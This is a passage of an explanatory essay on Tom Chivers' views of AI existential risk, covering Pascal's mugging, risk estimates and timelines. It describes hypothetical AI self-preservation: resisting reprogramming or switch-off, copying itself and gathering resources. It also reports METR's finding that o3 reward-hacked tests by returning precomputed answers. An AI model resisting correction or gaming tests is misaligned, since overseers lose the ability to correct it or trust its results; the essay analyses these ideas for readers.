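An AI with the broom's goal would reason in the same way. It would try to stop anyone from reprogramming it, because the cauldron would be less likely to be full if the AI stopped caring about it. An UnHerd article applied the same argument to the off switch, since a broom that is switched off can't fill anything. The AI might fight back or copy itself elsewhere. It would also have a reason to gather resources and brainpower, which help with almost any goal. Paul Crowley gave Chivers the example of a chess computer that takes over Jupiter and begins to suspect that something matters more than chess. Crowley said it would suppress the thought because thinking that way wouldn't help it win chess games.

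In his review of the book, Peter McCluskey, a long-standing member of the rationalist community, raised a difficulty with the Odysseus story. The Sirens might only persuade Odysseus that he can listen and still get home, without changing what he wants. A changed goal and a mistaken belief call for different defences, and people find them hard to tell apart in themselves because they confuse their ultimate goals with the steps towards them. McCluskey thought the idea of a utility function was clear for agents that researchers can describe mathematically but much less clear for anything resembling a human.

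The AI researcher Murray Shanahan told Chivers that the first step in making an AI safe is a stable reward function, since nobody wants a cancer-curing machine that takes up ornithology after three days. But Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation funds AI safety research, asked Chivers to imagine an AI that had locked in the values of 1800. Both men have a point, so designers need more than the right initial goal. They also need an AI that will let people change its goals later, and the broom's reasoning gives it a motive to refuse.

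The Church Times editorial *Mind of its own* (2019) concluded that AI depends on its programmers' foresight and can go wrong if they overlook a single eventuality. That is true of the broom, which follows an explicit command. But modern AI learns from data, and its makers can't find its goals in a list of instructions, so more careful programmers would not be enough.

### Knowing what people mean

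On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg objected that nerds were imagining superintelligence as "the extreme nerd", unable to infer anything beyond the literal meaning of its orders. Most people instinctively think a really intelligent machine would know not to destroy the world to make a cup of tea. Chivers agreed with the description but said the machine might know we hadn't wanted that. "But we haven't told it to care," he said. He used "intelligence" to mean only the ability to solve problems, which he separated from wisdom and morality.

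Greenberg had this conversation in January 2022, before ChatGPT. Language models now usually interpret even vague or badly worded requests correctly. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* argues that the most advanced systems seem much more human than people making the classic arguments could have expected. Greenberg's objection therefore looks strong against any story in which a misunderstanding leads to disaster, but it is weaker against Chivers' reply, in which he grants that the machine understands.

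METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported behaviour close to what Chivers described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one test, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, it found the answer the scoring software had already worked out and returned that. METR concluded that such models understood what users wanted, because they disavowed cheating when asked about it. o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see how METR would score it, and in under 1% on another set of tasks.

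These results support Chivers' distinction between knowing and caring. They don't show a machine that pursues one number regardless of the consequences, since o3 did most of its tasks without cheating and its behaviour depended heavily on the setting. Cheating on a test is also far less extreme than converting the planet into paperclips.

### Why other AIs might not stop it

Other AIs might be able to stop even a capable AI with a bad goal. McCluskey thought the book covered nearly all the claims by Yudkowsky and Bostrom that a general reader could follow. His one complaint was that Chivers gave only "vague hints" about why other AIs couldn't stop a bad one. Many leading rationalists believe that the first AI to pass some threshold, such as human-level intelligence, will gain a decisive advantage over all others. McCluskey called this belief controversial. It is easier to accept if AI improves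 itself very suddenly, though he thought it might be true even if progress is slower.

The fourth premise depends on filling this gap. If hundreds of AIs have similar abilities and different goals, the one making paperclips would have to overcome the others, and people would have help noticing and stopping it. Chivers told Leslie that an AI could hunt down the survivors of a catastrophe, which assumes that nothing equally powerful is protecting them. He may have said more in the subscribers' part of the interview, where they discussed how a disaster might unfold.

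Having many AIs would not guarantee safety either. In the Texas tournament, the evolved network beat a whole field of rivals with one trick because they all enlarged their boards in the same way. AIs that share a design or a training method could share a weakness too.

### What he told the Scottish Parliament

At the Scottish Parliament, Chivers left superintelligence out but started from a similar idea. In the talk, published by Scotland's Futures Forum, he said it matters whether a machine is competent and whether it is doing what we want "or doing other things". He then described how quickly machines were becoming competent. Algorithms could write simple financial news, though without "style or élan". GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released that year, had turned one line of Tolkien into a thousand words of bad fan fiction. Another system had just passed an American science test for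 13- and 14-year-olds.

He described a neural network as a black box. Engineers put in vast amounts of data and check whether the results look good, but they don't know how the network produces them, so it may fail in unexpected ways. Amazon had scrapped a hiring algorithm because, he said, its data favoured white men. This is an everyday case of a system learning the wrong target. When he returned to biased algorithms with Leslie in 2023, he added that people should always ask what they are comparing the algorithm with, because a biased algorithm is easier to adjust than a biased person.

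Chivers expected AI to help many workers rather than replace them. He gave the example of a radiologist and an AI that each judge 90% of scans correctly. Because they make different mistakes, he said, together they reach about 99%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of scans, both are wrong on 1%, and they disagree on the other 18%. Accuracy reaches 99% only if someone always resolves those disagreements correctly. A hospital could instead treat a scan as suspicious if either of them flags it. If the 90% applies to sick and healthy patients alike, this would catch 99% of cancers but also raise a false alarm for 19% of healthy patients.

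He was less cheerful about the speed of change. The Spinning Jenny, an 18th-century machine for making yarn, put people out of work. New jobs eventually appeared, but only after those people had gone through years of hardship. Some people think AI will replace human workers almost entirely, as the car replaced horses. Chivers thought this fear was probably overstated but couldn't dismiss it.

He also worried that people would believe faked videos and that politicians would use them as an excuse to dismiss real ones. If a recording like the 2016 one of Donald Trump talking about grabbing women came out now, Trump could say it was fake. Chivers thought sharing health records involved an unavoidable trade-off. Researchers trying to predict Alzheimer's disease from brain scans often have only a few hundred or a few thousand scans, and more sharing would help. But a patient's age, GP, hospital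 and condition may be enough to identify him without his name, and an insurer could use the data to raise his premiums.

Chivers' last slide was about what legislators should do. He admitted that he didn't know, but he made three suggestions. Patients should be able to keep their data out of research, even if that does some harm to science. Governments should find ways to tax a high-tech economy and redistribute money to the people it leaves behind, a view he said might be "political rather than analytical". And somebody had to warn the public that much of what they see online is untrustworthy, without persuading them to trust nothing.

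Only the first of these was close to a policy, and it has a drawback he didn't mention. If the patients who opt out differ from those who stay, the remaining data will be skewed, which is the problem he had just described at Amazon. He left the details of taxation to the politicians and offered no method for restoring trust. He told them that government is rightly slow and that the law might struggle to keep up with AI, "so good luck with that, I guess".

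## How seriously he thought the risk should be taken

### An idea that sounds like science fiction

Chivers told Greenberg that people can accept each step in the argument for AI risk and still reject the conclusion because it sounds like science fiction. They decide it is weird and go back to worrying about climate change or racism, which he agreed were real problems. One step was the forecast that AGI would probably arrive in his lifetime or, failing that, his children's. He admired the rationalists for continuing to follow the argument after it became strange.

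A conclusion that depends on many steps may be unlikely but still alarming. If an argument has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 3%, slightly higher than the chance of rolling double ones with two dice. Chivers used the same comparison in 2023, when he told Leslie that many people he took seriously put the chance of AI going really badly wrong at "the sort of rolling double-ones level or higher". Someone who doubts every step can therefore end up with a risk that Chivers thought worth worrying about. The figure will be far lower for anyone who thinks one of the steps is nearly impossible, and nobody has measured how likely any of the steps is.

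Strangeness is a poor reason to reject an argument, but a history of similar arguments failing is a better one. A listener to The Studies Show, the podcast Chivers co-hosts, compared the case for AI risk with Thomas Malthus's prediction in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. Malthus's reasoning also looked sound, but he didn't foresee how much farming would improve. The listener also asked, in 2023, why AI that was almost superintelligent wasn't already doing serious harm. METR later found that OpenAI's o3 cheated on its tests, which is a mild example of what he was asking for, though far from a catastrophe. Another listener distrusted any timeline from an industry that had promised to make truck drivers obsolete years earlier.

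Chivers accepted that the rationalists might be wrong. He told Greenberg that AGI might turn out to be harmless for some unforeseen reason, or might need only "a bit of fixing" by clever people. He concluded that society needs some people who will follow odd chains of reasoning to the end, because otherwise it will miss big problems. This conclusion is much easier to defend than the claim that disaster is likely. It justifies paying for some AI safety research, but it doesn't settle how much.

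He gave Leslie two more reasons why the media sidelined AI risk. Some people suspect technology companies of using the subject to distract from biased algorithms and from their own enrichment, and it is hard to explain in an 800-word newspaper column. The public has since become much more aware of the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views.

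### Pascal's mugging

In the interview published in 2021, Chivers said it was "up for debate" whether superintelligent AI was a serious problem, but he found it plausible. The interviewer asked whether existential risk was the biggest problem facing humanity, as many rationalists and effective altruists believe. Chivers called this a tricky question, but said the case was legitimate if you followed the maths through.

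The maths he had in mind came from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where Bostrom supposed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and could support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. Extinction would prevent all of them, so even a very small reduction in its probability is worth an enormous number of lives on average. Chivers said he was sympathetic to this argument but that it always reminded him of Pascal's mugging.

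In his telling, a stranger in the street asks for your wallet and promises to bring it back tomorrow with ten times as much money in it. You refuse, so he raises the offer to a billion times as much, then a trillion. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is honest, an offer of two billion times your money is mathematically a good bet, because the average return is twice what you hand over. He can always name a figure large enough to outweigh your doubts, unless you trust him less as his promises grow. The thought experiment is a play on Pascal's wager, the argument that a finite amount of worship is worth giving for a chance of infinite reward.

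Chivers sometimes wondered whether people who funded AI safety were falling for the same trick. He thought the work was important and was glad some people did it, but he gave his own money to GiveWell and was happy for it to go to malaria prevention and deworming.

He had two reasons. He distrusted tiny chances of vast payoffs, and he didn't think his money would make a difference to large research institutes, whereas it would in the fight against malaria. Either reason could be right without the other. A small donor might be unable to prevent disaster even if it were as likely as not, and his distrust of tiny chances could be justified even if the institutes were desperate for cash.

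An invented example shows why the first reason tempted him. Suppose a $5,000 gift to AI safety research cuts the risk of extinction by one in 10^15. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the gift saves 0.000008 lives on average. If 10^16 future people count, it saves 10. GiveWell has estimated in recent years that its top charities save a life for around $5,000, so giving them the same money would save about one life. The gift to AI research is therefore either 125,000 times worse or ten times better, depending on whether one counts people who may never exist. The one in 10^15 figure is also an assumption that no donor could check.

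Malaria prevention suits a donor who distrusts long shots, but deworming is a less obvious choice. GiveWell has said that deworming may have little or no effect, and that the case for it rests on a chance of large gains at very low cost. So Chivers' donations included a gamble, though one with far better odds than the mugger's.

### What counts as a tiny chance

A reader of the interview objected that Chivers was misusing the term "Pascal's mugging". The reader wrote that it concerns probabilities below about one in a trillion, where it is unclear whether ordinary expected-value calculations should apply. The probabilities people usually give for an AI catastrophe are much larger.

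Chivers gave Leslie several estimates of the risk. AI researchers tended to say between 5% and 15% for "very bad" outcomes, though he warned that some included outcomes less bad than extinction. Scott Alexander said 33% and thought he was more optimistic than most people he spoke to. Yudkowsky thought humanity had already lost. Chivers chose Gary Marcus as his sceptic, an AI researcher who doubts that the technology is advancing as fast as others think. He first reported Marcus as saying that *if* there was a 1% chance of catastrophe, it deserved attention. A few sentences later he said that Marcus "thinks 1%", which doesn't follow from the first statement.

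A commenter on The Studies Show quoted lower forecasts from a tournament in which the median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate predictions, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3.9%. The two groups' estimates barely moved closer even after they read each other's reasons. Both figures happen to be close to Chivers' own comparisons with dice. He told Leslie that even a 1% risk was not trivial, since it was more likely than rolling three sixes in a row, which has a 0.46% chance. His other comparison, double ones, has a 2.8% chance. By 2026, Axios was reporting odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

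These figures are estimates, and the experts could all be wrong, as the listener who brought up Malthus pointed out. But even 0.38% is almost four billion times one in a trillion. A sceptic would have to give each step of a five-step argument a chance of only about 0.4% to bring the total down to one in a trillion. So the reader was right that the danger itself is not a Pascal's mugging.

A donor, however, has to consider the chance that one gift prevents a disaster, rather than choosing between extinction and survival. In the example that chance is one in 10^15, well below the reader's threshold. This probably doesn't rescue Chivers' first reason, because the same is true of any small contribution to a large effort. A single vote almost never decides an election, but voting isn't a Pascal's mugging if the election matters and the votes together decide it.

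It makes more sense to judge the research as a whole. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion spent on GiveWell's top charities would save about 200,000 people. To save as many of the 8 billion people now alive, $1 billion of AI safety research would have to cut the chance of extinction by one in 40,000. That is less than 1% of the risk the superforecasters estimated, and the calculation excludes future generations. Nobody knows whether the research would achieve this, but a donor can investigate it without multiplying by 10^16.

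The reader's objection doesn't affect Chivers' second reason, which doesn't depend on how likely the disaster is. But that reason needs evidence he didn't give. The value of another donation depends on what it would pay for, not on the size of the institute. A charity that buys mosquito nets can be very large and still turn another few dollars into another net. In AI research, another donation might help pay another scientist, or it might change nothing because the institute can't find anyone suitable to hire. Chivers may have been right about the institutes he had in mind, but he cited no figures for their budgets or their need for money.

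The reader suggested that Chivers was really worried about "cause robustness" or "conjunctive arguments", meaning that the case for AI safety depends on many uncertain claims all being true. This describes his hesitation better than Pascal's mugging does. Someone can also prefer malaria charities for this reason without calling it irrational to give to AI safety, and Chivers said he didn't think that choice was mad.

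### A bigger threat than climate change

By April 2023 Chivers sounded more worried. Leslie suggested that AI was a bigger existential threat than climate change and that people wrongly paid more attention to climate change. Chivers said, "I think that's right." As he understood the mainstream forecasts, climate change would bring new droughts and floods, but the median person in 2100 would still be better off than the median person in 2000, though not by as much as without climate change. He added that the forecasts could be too optimistic and that people should pay attention to the worst possibilities, such as a runaway greenhouse effect. He also thought humanity would survive a nuclear war, though in a much worse state for the first 50 or 100 years. But he saw "a quite realistic scenario" in which AI was a genuine existential threat.

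This ranking depends on his strict definition of an existential threat as extinction or something equally bad and permanent. A problem that falls well short of that can still deserve more money and attention if the harm is nearly certain or people know how to reduce it. Chivers followed that reasoning when he donated to fight malaria, which doesn't threaten to end humanity either.

Chivers gave no probability of his own in either interview, so the difference between them doesn't show that he changed his mind. In the earlier one, he said that "maybe there's a very low chance" of a dangerous superintelligence while explaining why even a small risk could matter. In the later one, he quoted experts who put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

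### How soon

Chivers was just as cautious about dates. His remark to Greenberg about his own or his children's lifetime allows for most of a century. He was more specific with Leslie, but again he mostly reported other people's forecasts. He cited a survey in which the average AI researcher saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2065, and said that after ChatGPT, researchers were talking about 20 or 30 years. He had heard rumours from OpenAI that GPT-5 would achieve generality, but gave them little weight. He also warned that experts can be badly wrong, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear power "moonshine" just before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could produce it.

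The AI pioneer John McCarthy said that machines would be as smart as people in 5 to 500 years. Chivers thought it now felt "closer to 5 than 500". Taken literally, that covers any date before about 2275, so he was describing a feeling more than making a forecast.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", was far more definite. Its contributors all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. That is a higher bar than AGI, which only has to match a person at most intellectual tasks. If they are right, AGI will arrive well within Chivers' lifetime and about two decades sooner than the researchers he cited in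 2023 expected. His statement to Greenberg would then be correct, but it would also be correct if AGI took another forty years.

### After 2023

In *The AI apocalypse debate*, a September 2023 episode of The Studies Show, Chivers answered questions from his co-host Stuart Ritchie, who played a sceptic. The show notes link to a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace, but also to an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee on why he wasn't worried about existential risk, and to a *Nature* editorial that called the focus on doomsday a distraction. One listener who had thought the fear was overblown science fiction said the episode made it tangible. Another complained that Chivers and Ritchie were more demanding about evidence on subjects such as breastfeeding or psychedelics. The complaint is fair, though researchers can run trials on those subjects but not on human extinction.

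Three of Chivers' 2024 interviews about Bayes also covered AI: Breaking Math's *Bayes' Theorem Explains It All*, one on Converging Dialogues, and Curious Worldview's *It's Bayes All The Way Down*. None of their published descriptions mentions extinction. In another podcast interview that August, Chivers explained how he had become interested in Bayes. Clearly still fond of the rationalists, he described them as a "community of nerds" and said he didn't consider them a cult, though he could see why people sometimes did.

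No interview or programme description from 2024 to 2026 shows a change in his view of the risk. The interview with Leslie, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, is the latest one available as text in which he sets out that view.
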